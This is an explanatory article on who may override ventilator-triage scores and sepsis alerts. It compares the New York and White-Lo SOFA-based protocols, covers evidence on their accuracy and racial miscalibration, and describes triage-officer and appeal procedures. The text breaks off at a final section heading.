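# Who may override a triage algorithm: ventilator scores, sepsis alerts and the authority of clinicians and AI

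## Triage, shortages and what it means to override

Triage means sorting patients by who gets treatment first, or at all, when staff cannot treat everyone at once. Emergency departments do it every day, ambulance crews do it at the scene of a crash, and hospitals may have to do it with life-support machines in a pandemic. The sorting often involves an algorithm, a fixed procedure that takes facts about a patient and returns a number, a category or a warning. It can be anything from a table of points on paper to a model trained on the records of past patients. Doctors and nurses sometimes think the result is wrong. Hospitals, health departments, courts and legislatures have differed on whether clinicians may then act on their own judgement, and on who may stop them if they do.

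Much of the experience comes from the intensive care unit (ICU), a ward with the staff and equipment to support patients whose organs are failing. Many of these patients cannot breathe well enough alone and need a mechanical ventilator, a machine that pushes air into the lungs, usually through a tube in the windpipe. A patient who needs a ventilator and does not get one will usually die. In *Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (2007), a draft rationing plan, the New York State Department of Health reasoned that beyond a certain number, extra ventilators would save no lives because no trained staff would be free to operate them.

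The rest of the experience comes from routine care on ordinary wards. Early-warning systems there use a score or model to monitor patient data and alert staff when someone is likely to be deteriorating or to have sepsis. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill within days, sometimes hours, and its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, look like those of many less serious illnesses.

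### From ordinary care to crisis care

American hospitals based their pandemic plans largely on national frameworks, according to *US Clinicians’ Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care* (2020). The main one is the Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care Guidance* (2009), which a committee wrote in a few weeks during the H1N1 influenza pandemic. The committee described a continuum with three levels of care. In conventional care, a hospital uses its usual space, staff and supplies. In contingency care, it adapts them, and patients still get care that is "functionally equivalent" to the usual kind, at a slightly higher risk. For example, a nurse who gives an unfamiliar substitute drug is a little more likely to get the dose wrong. Crisis care begins when resources no longer suffice for the usual standard, whatever the staff do. The committee called the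 move to crisis care a forced choice, because a hospital that carries on as normal will probably see more deaths.

A hospital has a good deal to try before it chooses between patients. ASPR TRACIE's *Template* for a hospital crisis plan, which a federal information service for emergency planners published after the worst COVID-19 surges, sets out the measures roughly in order of the harm they risk:

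- Conserve: start dialysis at a higher level of potassium in the blood than usual.
- Substitute: squeeze air into a patient's lungs with a hand-held bag until a ventilator comes free.
- Adapt: shorten each dialysis session so that more patients get one.
- Re-use: sterilise tubing that staff would normally throw away.
- Reallocate: withdraw the resource from a patient with a poor prognosis and give it to someone with a better one.

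Reallocation is the only response to a shortage that takes a resource from one patient to give it to another. The Institute of Medicine wanted hospitals to meet several conditions, or at least be in the process of meeting them, before starting formal triage of this sort. The hospital must have used all its spare capacity and done all it can to conserve supplies and find substitutes. It must have asked local and regional health officials for more resources, and found that outside supplies are insufficient and that transferring patients is impossible or too slow. A state of emergency must be in force or expected.

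Crisis standards of care then apply. These are rules for a declared shortage so severe that some patients cannot get treatment they would normally receive. Medical ethics still applies. The committee held that clinicians in a crisis may give scarce treatment first to the patients most likely to benefit, and that they remain accountable for how they do it.

Algorithms enter this scheme in proactive triage, which the Institute of Medicine committee recommended for slower emergencies such as pandemics, when managers know roughly what they have and what they need. A triage team works with a structured decision tool, under state guidance and with legal protection. Straight after an explosion, by contrast, doctors send victims to the operating rooms on clinical judgement, without knowing how many more are coming. The committee called this reactive triage and left it to triage officers. In most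 protocols, a triage officer or triage team is a clinician or group that assigns priority for a scarce resource and is not treating the patient. Proactive triage also includes reassessing patients already on treatment, which may end in reallocation. The committee thought this the least practised and least well-defined form of triage, and perhaps the hardest ethically.

### Who declares a crisis

Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, a state government formally declares that crisis standards are in operation, usually after hospitals have requested it through their local health authorities. The declaration allows the use of special powers and legal protection for clinicians who ration care, so a doctor who rations without a declaration may be subject to the ordinary standard of care.

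Idaho went through the whole procedure in January 2022, when staff were off sick with Omicron and blood was short. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *Idaho activates crisis standards of care in three health districts*, one hospital group, Saint Alphonsus, asked for crisis standards of care to be activated. An advisory committee met on January 21 and recommended activating them across the state. The department's director, Dave Jeppesen, looked at hospital capacity in each region and on January 24 activated the standards in only three southern districts. Hospitals there could apply them as needed, under their own policies, or carry on as before if they were coping.

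Other states divided the job differently. The Network for Public Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2022), a table of pandemic activations, records that New Hampshire's governor ordered the health commissioner to adopt and activate the state plan in April 2020, that Arizona's activation in June 2020 left the matter to hospitals' discretion, and that the University of Nebraska Medical Center activated crisis standards for itself in January 2022. *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic* (Romney, Fox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 state plans and found clear indicators, triggers and lines of responsibility in only 16.

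A declaration may also fail to reflect conditions on the wards. Butler, Wightman and colleagues (2023), in *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity*, interviewed 23 clinicians, nearly all of them physicians, about the second year of the pandemic. Several believed they had worked in crisis conditions long before any official declaration, or without one, and participants said that declarations changed little in their daily work. The researchers looked for clinicians in places with reported shortages and then asked them to suggest colleagues, so the interviews cannot show how common this was, but they do show that rationing can start before a crisis is officially declared.

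### A points score, a rule-based alert and a learned prediction

The algorithms in question differ in where their rules come from, and this affects how a clinician can argue with them.

A person can calculate a points score by hand. The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which most ventilator protocols use, gives points for dysfunction in six organ systems, for a total between 0 and 24. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI* (2024) lists it among tools whose rules rest on expert consensus. A doctor who doubts a SOFA score can see how many points each organ system contributed and say, for instance, that the kidney points reflect an old illness and not the present one.

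A rule-based alert applies fixed conditions automatically. The software might check each new reading and warn the nurse when a patient's temperature is above 38°C and the pulse above 90. Someone chose those limits in advance, and anyone can read them. The computer adds constant checking of every patient, without anyone having to ask for it.

To make a machine-learned prediction model, developers give a computer the records of many past patients, and it finds which combinations of facts tended to precede the outcome. *Decision Support Interventions*, from ONC, the federal office that certifies health-record software, refers to "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data". (ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* has since removed and revised certification requirements, but the distinction between learned and hand-written rules is useful whatever its legal force.) The examples in ONC's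 *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023), a set of slides on the rule as first proposed, range from neural networks that predict the onset of sepsis to APACHE IV, a regression model that estimates an ICU patient's risk of dying in hospital. A clinician at the bedside generally cannot redo a large model's calculation, so she can only weigh the probability it produces against what she knows about the patient.

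In practice, hospitals combine these kinds. A hospital may use a learned model to estimate a probability and alert a nurse whenever it passes a limit that people have chosen. In health law and informatics, all three kinds are called clinical decision support, meaning software whose prediction or recommendation informs a decision about a patient's care, although a points score can be calculated without software.

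### Override and overrule

Overriding means setting aside the output of a score, an alert or an AI system, while overruling means setting aside the decision of another person or body. Either can happen without the other. A triage officer who follows the score and refuses a ventilator that the treating doctor wants overrules the doctor but does not override the score. If the officer instead agrees with the doctor that the score is wrong for the patient, the officer overrides the score without overruling anyone. Overriding and overruling both depend on decision authority, the right to make a decision that stands unless someone entitled to do so changes it. Idaho's advisory committee had no such authority in January 2022, so its recommendation of a statewide activation could go unfollowed without anyone breaking a rule.

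Disputes about triage algorithms fall into four relations of authority. The examples that follow are invented.

Whether a clinician can override a triage score depends on the clinician's role. Suppose a ventilator protocol puts a woman in the lowest priority group because of her kidney points, but her ICU doctor knows that she has been on dialysis for years and is otherwise doing well, and wants to move her up. New York's 2007 draft had supervising physicians allocate ventilators, not the clinicians treating the patient. Under a plan like that, the ICU doctor could argue for moving her up, but a supervising physician would decide.

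The decision often belongs to a triage officer, who may disagree with the treating doctor. For example, a doctor might request the last free ventilator for a man with pneumonia, and the triage officer, who has never met him, might assign it to another patient. The New York State Department of Health explained that the roles are divided because, in a shortage, the duty to care for the patient in front of you conflicts with the duty to use scarce resources wisely. Giving the second duty to someone else lets the treating doctor keep acting in the patient's interest.

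An appeal body, a court or a regulator may review a triage decision. For example, a daughter might appeal against the withdrawal of her father's ventilator, and three members of the hospital's ethics committee might reverse the decision because the triage team added up his points wrongly. This kind of appeal body deals with one patient and must act quickly enough to help him. A regulator more often challenges the rules themselves, which changes the outcome for people who never complained. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office for Civil Rights, gives the example of a triage flowchart that screens out people with disabilities without assessing each person's health, a flaw that correcting one patient's score would not fix.

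A hospital can also put its own authority behind an algorithm. For example, a sepsis alert may appear for a man on a surgical ward whose nurse is fairly sure that his pulse is fast because he is in pain. The hospital's protocol still requires her to take blood for testing within the hour. The software has no authority over her, but the hospital does, and it has decided in advance that an alert is reason enough to act. If she skips the test, she overrides the alert and also breaks a rule. Her freedom to do so depends on whether the protocol lets her record a reason or call a doctor who can release her from the requirement.

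### What ventilators and alerts have in common

A pandemic rationing plan and a sepsis alert both make an algorithm's output the default and make someone answer for departing from it, though the plan may go unused for decades and the alert can appear many times in a shift. Before a hospital has a sepsis alert, a nurse who decides that a patient's fast pulse is due to pain does not have to justify that decision to anyone. Once the alert exists, the same judgement becomes a departure from the default, and she may have to give a reason. Similarly, once a ventilator score is in use, an ICU doctor who would rank patients differently is departing from the default. The difficulty of overriding the default varies widely, from a warning that anyone can dismiss with a click to a ranking that only a committee can change.

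The 2024 American civil-rights rule that the HHS Office for Civil Rights explained in its letter covers "any automated or non-automated tool" that supports clinical decisions, so it also applies to both paper flowcharts for crisis triage and neural networks. The letter's suggestions for reducing the risk of discrimination include having staff who can override a tool's decision and report it.

Overriding a sepsis alert differs from overriding a triage score mainly in who a mistake harms. If a nurse wrongly ignores a sepsis alert, the patient it concerns suffers, and if she wrongly obeys it, the same patient has a needless blood test or course of antibiotics. Other patients lose a little of her time, which matters when alerts are frequent, but that loss is spread among them. Once ventilators are rationed, a doctor who moves one patient up the list moves another down. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues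 (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, built a computer model of rationing from the records of a New York City hospital system that owned 263 ventilators before the pandemic, and set rationing to begin when 95% of them, about 250, were in use.

Clinicians who ignore the score are still choosing who gets a ventilator, because if nobody ranks the patients, the ventilators go to whoever arrived first. Walsh and colleagues describe this as common practice outside a crisis and say it takes no account of who is likely to survive. One Idaho doctor told Butler and colleagues that the triage committee there never met to rank patients, and that beds went by order of arrival or to whoever was lucky enough to get the first call in.

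The treating doctor usually knows more about the patient than any score captures, which is a strong reason to let the doctor override an alert. In a shortage, however, the same doctor knows almost nothing about the person who will go without. One clinician in California said of moving a patient into an ICU bed while others waited, "I can only advocate for the patients I'm taking care of."

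## How ventilator-allocation scores rank patients and how well they predict

Rationing ventilators means comparing patients in different wards with different diseases, so planners score everyone on the same few measurements. Most American protocols use the SOFA score, which intensive-care specialists published in the 1990s to describe how badly a patient's organs are working. Planners later adopted it as a proxy for the risk of death. How accurately it predicts death affects how free anyone should be to depart from it.

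### The SOFA score, organ by organ

A doctor scores each of six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (worst) and adds up the points. For the lungs, the doctor divides the pressure of oxygen in the patient's arteries by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient is breathing. This ratio falls as the lungs fail. The score for blood clotting is based on the platelet count, the liver score on bilirubin, a pigment that builds up when the liver cannot clear it, and the kidney score on creatinine, a waste product. The brain score is based on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 to 15 and rates how a patient opens the eyes, speaks and moves. For the circulation, low blood pressure scores one point, and higher scores depend on how much of a drug such as norepinephrine the patient needs to keep the pressure up.

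The cut-offs below come from the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015). Drug doses are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

| System | Measure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen ratio (mmHg) | over 400 | under 400 | under 300 | under 200 | under 100 |
| Clotting | Platelets (thousands per microlitre) | over 150 | under 150 | under 100 | under 50 | under 20 |
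| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dL) | under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | over 11.9 |
| Circulation | Blood pressure, or drugs to support it | normal | mean pressure under 70 mmHg | dopamine up to 5 | dopamine 6–15, or epinephrine or norepinephrine up to 0.1 | dopamine over 15, or epinephrine or norepinephrine over 0.1 |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | under 6 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine (mg/dL) | under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9 | over 4.9 |

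The score weights all six organ systems equally, so four points for a very low platelet count count as much as four points for a deep coma. It also does not account for how long an organ has been failing. A creatinine level over 4.9 adds four points whether the kidneys failed yesterday or ten years ago.

The task force, a state body of doctors, lawyers, ethicists and clergy, acknowledged that SOFA did not always give a sound prognosis for individual patients, citing studies, several of them from the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. It kept the score pending a better one, because doctors can calculate it quickly and it leaves out opinions about a patient's quality of life. For children, it told doctors to use their own judgement within a fixed list of clinical factors, because it found that nobody had validated a children's scoring system for triage.

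### New York's three steps

New York aimed to save the most lives, and its task force considered only whether a patient would survive the present illness, not how long they would live afterward.

In the first step, the patient's own doctor looks for conditions that cause immediate or near-immediate death even with aggressive treatment. These include certain cardiac arrests (such as those that nobody witnessed or that do not respond to treatment), irreversible low blood pressure, brain injury with no movement in response to pain, burns with a predicted survival of 10% or less, and any other condition that would kill as quickly despite such treatment. A patient with one of these conditions gets a ventilator only if one is free and nobody else needs it.

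The state's 2007 draft had a longer list of exclusion criteria. Han and Koch (2020), who both worked for the task force, explained in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* that the task force removed dialysis from the list because it does not predict death in the short term. The task force also refused to exclude patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, since someone who declines resuscitation after a cardiac arrest may still want a ventilator.

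In the second step, a triage officer or committee turns the SOFA score into a colour:

- Red, the highest priority: a score of 7 or less, or failure of a single organ.
- Yellow, intermediate: 8 to 11.
- Blue, no ventilator while others need one: over 11, or any condition on the exclusion list.
- Green: well enough to do without a ventilator for now.

The officer may not compare two patients of the same colour. In the task force's view, a score of 5 does not indicate a lower risk of death than a score of 6, so if there are more red patients than ventilators, the officer draws lots.

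The third step applies to patients already on a ventilator. Their doctors recalculate SOFA after 48 hours and again after 120, and consider both the score and how it has changed. For example, a man might start in yellow with a score of 10 and get a ventilator because no red patient was waiting. If his score has dropped to 9 at 48 hours, he moves up to red. If it is still 10, he becomes blue and can lose the ventilator to a red patient who needs it. This one-point difference between the top and bottom categories could come from his platelet count rising from 95 to 105.

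The 120-hour check is stricter. A patient is red only if their score is 7 or less and has fallen by at least three points in the previous 72 hours. If it has fallen by less than that, the patient is yellow, and if it has not fallen at all, the patient is blue, even with a score as low as 5. Doctors then repeat the check every 48 hours.

These rules have gaps. Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* that the published chart gives no colour for a score of exactly 7, although a footnote in the guidelines treats it as red. The 120-hour chart has no row for a patient who is improving but still scores between 8 and 11, so a triage officer would have to decide that patient's priority without a rule.

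### White and Lo's points for other illness

White and Lo, two American physicians who work on medical ethics, thought it wrong to consider only whether a patient would survive to leave hospital. In *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds* (2020), they argued that many people would favour a patient who stands to lose 40 years of life over one whose chronic illness will probably be fatal within a few years. They pointed out that American rules for allocating donor lungs already consider expected survival after the transplant.

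They also objected to exclusion lists, which some states used to deny ventilators to people with advanced heart failure, severe lung disease or severe cognitive impairment. Such lists apply a test of long-term prognosis to some diseases and not to others, and they imply that the excluded people's lives are not worth saving. New York's 2015 list is narrower than the lists they criticized. They proposed instead to keep everyone eligible and treat patients in order of rank until the ventilators ran out.

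*Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (White and Lo, 2020) is a model policy that many American hospitals were adopting in March 2020. Under its rules, the triage team converts a patient's SOFA score into one to four points: one for a score under 6, two for 6 to 8, three for 9 to 11, and four for 12 or more. The team adds two points for a major illness that substantially shortens life, such as moderate dementia or a cancer with an expected survival of under ten years, or four points for an illness likely to cause death within a year, such as severe chronic lung disease in a frail patient. Totals run from 1 to 8, and patients with lower totals have priority. A hospital can use the totals directly or sort patients into red (1 to 3), orange (4 to 5) and yellow (6 to 8). Yellow is the lowest-priority group in this policy, whereas New York uses yellow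 for its middle group.

If patients tie, the one in the younger age band goes first. The bands are 12 to 40, 41 to 60, 61 to 75, and over 75. In a hospital that uses the colour groups, age counts before the raw total, so a 39-year-old with three points would go ahead of a 62-year-old with one.

White and Lo's rules for reassessment are much looser than New York's and set no fixed hours. A team may withdraw a ventilator because of "worsening SOFA scores or overall clinical judgment" if other patients are waiting for one. Because the rules include clinical judgement, a team that relies on it does not override them.

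### Two patients, two rankings

Suppose two patients need the last ventilator. Both are invented.

Patient A has pneumonia and was healthy until last week. Her oxygen ratio is 150 (3 points), her platelets are 90 (2), she needs a low dose of norepinephrine (3) and her creatinine is 2.4 (2). Her liver and brain are normal, so her SOFA score is 10.

Patient B also has pneumonia, on top of severe chronic lung disease that has left him frail. His oxygen ratio of 150 scores 3 points, his platelet count of 140 scores 1 and his creatinine of 1.4 scores 1, for a total SOFA score of 5.

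Under New York's rules, neither patient meets an exclusion criterion. Patient A has a score of 10, which is in the yellow category, and Patient B has a score of 5, which is in the higher-priority red category, so B gets the ventilator.

Under White and Lo's rules, A's SOFA score converts to three points and she has no other illness, so her total is three. B gets one point for his SOFA score and four for his lung disease, for a total of five. A is in the red priority group and B is in the orange group, so A gets the ventilator.

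Small changes in the facts or the rules alter the result again. If B's lung disease were only moderately severe, it would add two points instead of four. He would then tie with A at 3, and the ventilator would go to whichever of them was in the younger age band. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* describes a version of the same scheme that Massachusetts used, with different cut-offs. A and B would still total 3 and 5 under that version, but both would be in the middle group, which ran from 3 to 5.

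Part of this disagreement is about values. New York's rule gives priority to patients who are more likely to survive the pneumonia, while White and Lo's also gives weight to the years that follow. No survival data could settle which rule is right. The choice between a middle group of 4 to 5 and one of 3 to 5 is harder to defend on principle. A doctor who objects to how her patient was ranked may disagree with the values, the cut-offs or the prediction, and evidence on accuracy can help only with objections to the prediction.

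### What happened to the patients the scores would have put last

Wunsch and colleagues conducted the largest direct test of the two protocols. They worked out which priority group each protocol would have assigned to patients in 40,439 admissions to 291 American ICUs in 2014 and 2015. All the patients had received a ventilator. There was no shortage in those years, so the researchers could see what happened to patients whom a protocol would have refused.

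| Protocol and measure | Lowest priority | Intermediate | Highest priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York: share of admissions | 9% | 14% | 77% |
| New York: survived to leave hospital | 39% | 67% | 83% |
| White and Lo: share of admissions | 4% | 14% | 81% |
| White and Lo: survived to leave hospital | 56% | 67% | 79% |

Both protocols give higher priority to patients who are more likely to survive. New York's separates patients more sharply, as one would expect from a rule based only on short-term survival. If a hospital moved 100 ventilators from New York's lowest-priority group to its highest-priority group, and everyone without a ventilator died, it would have 83 survivors instead of 39. The same move under White and Lo's rules would give 79 instead of 56.

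The table also shows how often the scores would have been wrong about individual patients. In New York's lowest-priority group, about 1,330 patients left hospital alive, and roughly a third of them went straight home. In White and Lo's lowest-priority group, more patients survived than died.

The two protocols rarely put the same patients last. Only 655 admissions, 1.6% of the total, were in the lowest group of both. About three times as many, roughly 2,000, were at opposite ends of the two rankings, with 1,434 in New York's lowest group and White and Lo's highest, and 580 the other way round. Some of this disagreement follows from the difference in values, since a previously healthy patient with several failing organs ranks low under New York's protocol and rather higher under White and Lo's. But a patient refused a ventilator in one hospital could fairly complain that another hospital,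 with an equally respectable protocol, would have put him in its highest group.

The timing of the measurements also affected how patients ranked. Wunsch and colleagues scored patients on their first measurements after reaching the ICU, then on their worst measurements from the first 24 hours. The SOFA score changed in 60% of admissions, and by two points or more in 19%. The lowest-priority group under New York's rules grew from 9% to 11% of admissions. Of the patients still in the ICU at 120 hours who were not already in that group, reassessment would have moved 28% into it. The true share would be higher, because the researchers could not tell from the records who had newly developed a condition on the exclusion list.

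The comparison is limited because the patients fell ill years before COVID-19 and the researchers had to approximate some diagnoses from the records. Some deaths also followed decisions to limit treatment. Only 53% of New York's lowest group were still receiving full therapy when they left the ICU. A few of the others might have lived with more treatment, which would make the score look more accurate than it was.

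### COVID-19, kidneys and race

COVID-19 showed that a rule putting everyone with a SOFA score of 7 or less in one group hardly separates patients whose lungs alone are failing. Their scores are low, so the lottery largely determines who gets a ventilator. When the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) replaced White and Lo's original rules, it dropped SOFA as the recommended measure. It cited a 2021 study by Raschke and colleagues of COVID-19 patients on ventilators, in which the score poorly distinguished those who would die from those who would survive.

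SOFA predicts death better in general intensive care. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) puts the original score's accuracy at 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor about 77% of the time. The score is therefore useful for sorting a large group of patients but unreliable for choosing between two of them. SOFA-2 has different thresholds and accounts for current organ-support treatments, so a hospital that adopts it cannot assume that New York's cut-offs of 7 and 11 still mean the same thing.

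A score can also consistently overestimate or underestimate risk for a whole group, which statisticians call miscalibration. The Pittsburgh policy relied on work by Ashana and colleagues, who found that existing scores overestimate the mortality of Black patients compared with white patients. In a shortage, a Black patient could therefore lose a ventilator to a white patient whose actual chance of survival was no better.

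The kidney points are one plausible source of the racial error. The policy lists chronic kidney disease among the conditions that give disadvantaged groups higher severity scores, and SOFA scores long-standing kidney damage the same way as new damage. White and Lo's original rules could count this damage twice. For example, a 70-year-old on dialysis might get four SOFA points for creatinine and then two more priority points for end-stage kidney disease. The policy doesn't estimate how much of the racial error comes from the kidney points.

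Wunsch and colleagues did not find that New York's rules singled out Black patients, who made up 12.4% of the lowest group and 12.8% of the highest. Under White and Lo's rules, the shares were 14.0% and 12.6%. Even equal shares would not rule out miscalibration, because Black patients could still have a different chance of living than other patients with the same score.

The University of Pittsburgh's 2021 version gives patients one to four points for their predicted risk of dying in hospital, preferably using a score called LAPS2, which the university judged more accurate and better calibrated for racial minorities. It subtracts one point for patients from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods and another for front-line essential workers. It still adds four points for an illness likely to kill within a year, and a clinician must judge this individually for each patient, without a list of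 diagnoses. But it no longer adds two points for illnesses that shorten life less severely, so a patient expected to live three more years ranks equally with one expected to live thirty.

### Simulated shortages

How much these errors matter depends on what a hospital would do without a score. *Evaluation of score-based tertiary triage policies during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Bartenschlager, Brunner and colleagues, 2024) simulated a full 60-bed ICU with between 12 and 60 more patients waiting, using the records of 1,083 patients treated in Augsburg, Germany, in late 2021. On three successive days, some of the patients in the beds could be replaced. The study compared ten ways of choosing among the patients and ran each scenario 1,000 times.

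With no replacement, about 24% of the patients in the ICU died. Lottery and first come, first served did hardly better, at 23% to 24%. Policies based on medical scores lowered mortality to between 21.5% and 5.7%, depending on how many patients were waiting and how many the model could replace. SAPS II, another score of acute illness, did best in every scenario. The researchers did not test SOFA itself because the hospital did not routinely store it.

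In the most favourable case, that is about 57 survivors in 60 beds instead of 46. But the study counted only deaths in the ICU, leaving out patients who were removed or never admitted in the simulation. The extra survivors represent eleven lives saved only if everyone without a bed dies. Some patients given priority under SAPS II have low scores because they are not very ill, and might have survived on an ordinary ward. The simulation is good evidence that allocating beds by score results in more ICU survivors than allocating them by chance, but weaker evidence of how many lives that saves.

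Walsh and colleagues built their New York platform to compare triage strategies more fully. It uses data from 2,365 patients who were on ventilators in one hospital system between March and June 2020, and simulates each of eight strategies 10,000 times: a lottery, first come, first served, New York's 2015 rules, an amended version of those rules, and protocols from Maryland, Pittsburgh, California and Saskatchewan. In the model, triage takes place at 10 a.m. each day under most strategies, and anyone who is refused a ventilator or loses one dies. A separate run lowers the probability of death to 90% or 70% for patients who survived in reality.

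Under the original New York strategy, after 120 hours, a patient with an unchanged score of 5 and a patient with a score of 15 are both classed as blue and have equal chances in the draw. The amended strategy addresses this by taking ventilators from the patients with the highest scores first.

Programming the protocols also showed that parts of them depend on a clinician's judgment. Walsh and colleagues could not program New York's final exclusion criterion, which covers any other rapidly fatal condition, and they had the same trouble with California's category for metastatic cancer with a year or less to live. The 2026 paper describes the method but does not yet show which of the eight strategies saves the most people, because the researchers said they would publish survival figures separately.

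### When an exception would save a life

The average advantage of a score is a reason to make few exceptions, because each one takes a ventilator from somebody else. Suppose a hospital using New York's rules can treat everyone except the lowest-priority group. A doctor argues for a man in that group. His score corresponds to a 39% chance of survival, but she knows things about him that raise it to 55%. She is right that the score underrates him, but the ventilator would probably come from someone in the intermediate group, where 67% survive, so on average the exception would lose lives. An exception saves more lives than it loses only if the patient's chances are better than those of the person displaced, and the treating doctor is seldom in a position to know that.

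The less accurately a score predicts survival, the less extra knowledge a clinician needs to improve on its ranking. Under White and Lo's original rules, 56% of patients in the lowest-priority group and 67% in the intermediate group left hospital alive, so fairly modest extra knowledge about a patient could reverse the order by that measure. Where SOFA barely distinguishes patients who survive from those who die, as in COVID-19, deferring to it saves few lives. This does not show that doctors would choose better, because neither Wunsch and colleagues nor Bartenschlager and colleagues tested clinicians' predictions against the scores.

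The right remedy for an individual error depends on its cause. If the points are wrong because someone misread a laboratory result or counted old kidney damage as new, a triage officer can correct them without abandoning the ranking, and should do the same for every patient in that position. If the score is wrong about a whole group, exceptions will help only the patients whose doctors notice and argue, so it is better to change the rule, as Pittsburgh did. If two patients are a point apart, the score gives little reason to prefer either. Letting a doctor choose between them would cause few extra deaths on average, but unlike a lottery, it would favour the patient with the more persuasive doctor.

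## Who decides in a triage protocol, and what hospitals did in the pandemic

Most American triage protocols divide the work to prevent a persuasive doctor from winning a ventilator for her own patient. The treating doctor supplies the facts, a triage officer or team assigns a priority, and a review committee hears objections. Hospitals worked hard to prepare this system in 2020, but when shortages came, many clinicians rationed care without it.

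### One request for a ventilator

The University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) sets out the procedure in detail for the university's six medical campuses. Suppose one of these hospitals is rationing ventilators and a woman on an ordinary ward is struggling to breathe. Her attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for her care, asks for an ICU bed but may not decide whether she gets it. The attending also may not decide whether the hospital is in crisis, because the working group reserved that decision for regional health authorities or the hospital's leaders.

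The request goes to a triage officer, a physician who ideally comes from intensive care or emergency medicine. If there are enough staff, a nurse or respiratory therapist and an administrator help the officer gather data and keep records. The officer calculates the woman's score from her SOFA points and any other illnesses that make short-term survival unlikely, and the score puts her in a priority category. The officer and the hospital's command centre then decide which categories can have ventilators that day. The working group wanted officers to apply the written criteria uniformly and generally consider nothing else. The officer and the attending agree on how to tell the woman and her family the decision, and the family and the woman also receive a written explanation in plain language.

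An emergency partly reverses this order. If the woman collapses before the officer has assessed her, the staff stabilise her as they normally would and may put her on a ventilator. A doctor can start ventilation without the officer's permission but cannot promise that it will continue. If the officer later places her in a category that is not getting ventilators, removing hers would be a reallocation.

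Under New York's 2015 guidelines, the attending examines the patient and sends the data to a triage officer or committee that has no direct contact with the patient. The officer or committee, not the attending, decides whether the patient gets a ventilator and, at the 48-hour and 120-hour checks, whether the patient keeps it. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law let each hospital choose between an officer and a committee because, as Han and Koch explained, some rural hospitals could not spare the staff for a committee.

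The California Department of Public Health was less specific in its *California SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic Crisis Care Guidelines* (2020), and left each hospital to determine its own procedure. It recommended that frontline clinicians supply their knowledge of the patient but otherwise stay out of the triage process, and that the triage team have no clinical responsibility for the patient. It also suggested that one team could serve several hospitals remotely. The department considered the process "far more important than the specific clinical decision tools", which might vary from one emergency to the next.

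Treating staff still have some influence on the result under all of these arrangements, because they produce some of the numbers. A platelet count comes from a laboratory, but the SOFA points for the brain depend on how someone at the bedside rates the patient's speech and movement. A doctor who wants a ventilator for a patient could rate a doubtful response generously, and a triage officer who never sees the patient would have trouble noticing.

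### What an appeal can correct

Under the University of California working group's rules, an appeal can only be about whether the triage team followed the policy, which in practice means whether it calculated the score correctly. The review committee does not consider objections to the scoring system itself. The attending normally makes the appeal, but another licensed professional caring for the patient, such as a nurse or clinical social worker, may do so after consulting the attending. The patient and family cannot appeal directly, though the attending should consider their concerns.

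If the triage team used yesterday's platelet count for the woman on the ward, her doctor can appeal, and the committee will recalculate the score. If the numbers are right but her doctor has watched her all morning and thinks she is doing much better than they indicate, the doctor can't appeal, because the disagreement is about prognosis. The doctor has to wait until the team next reassesses the patient and hope that her test results show the improvement by then.

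The committee independently checks for a catastrophic condition, one with roughly a 90% or higher risk of death, and recalculates the score from all the relevant information. It should ideally finish within 30 minutes of the request. The working group wanted the committee to include people from ethics, law, critical care, palliative care and the hospital's diversity office, along with representatives of the triage officers and teams. A hospital would therefore need to make sure that nobody reviewed their own decision.

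Every reallocation goes automatically to the committee, which must review it before anyone removes the ventilator. So does any priority that a team assigns to a patient who cannot make decisions and has nobody else to make them. Such a patient has no relative to question the result or press the attending to appeal, so a mistake would probably go unnoticed if review depended on complaints.

New York's appeals are similarly narrow. The task force limited them to procedural or technical injustices, such as a decision to withdraw a ventilator without considering all the relevant triage criteria. Such an appeal is meant to correct the fault before the decision takes effect. A broader review periodically examines all past cases to see whether staff followed the guidelines. It can improve later decisions, but it comes too late for a patient who has already lost a ventilator. Since the guidelines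 are voluntary, a New York hospital could adopt a more generous appeals process.

There are good reasons to keep appeals narrow. A committee that reopened every question of prognosis would keep patients waiting. It would also restore an advantage the protocol tries to remove, because a confident senior doctor would probably win more appeals than a nervous junior one. And no one at the hearing would speak for the patient who stood to lose the ventilator.

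The drawback is that appeals cannot correct the most common kind of error. In the study of American ICUs described earlier, most of the patients who survived despite being in New York's lowest-priority group had been scored correctly. The task force wrote that triage decisions should take account of "all relevant clinical factors" and treat each patient individually. Under its rules, the triage officer would have to do that in the initial decision, because an appeal cannot introduce a new opinion about the patient.

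### Why the treating doctor does not decide

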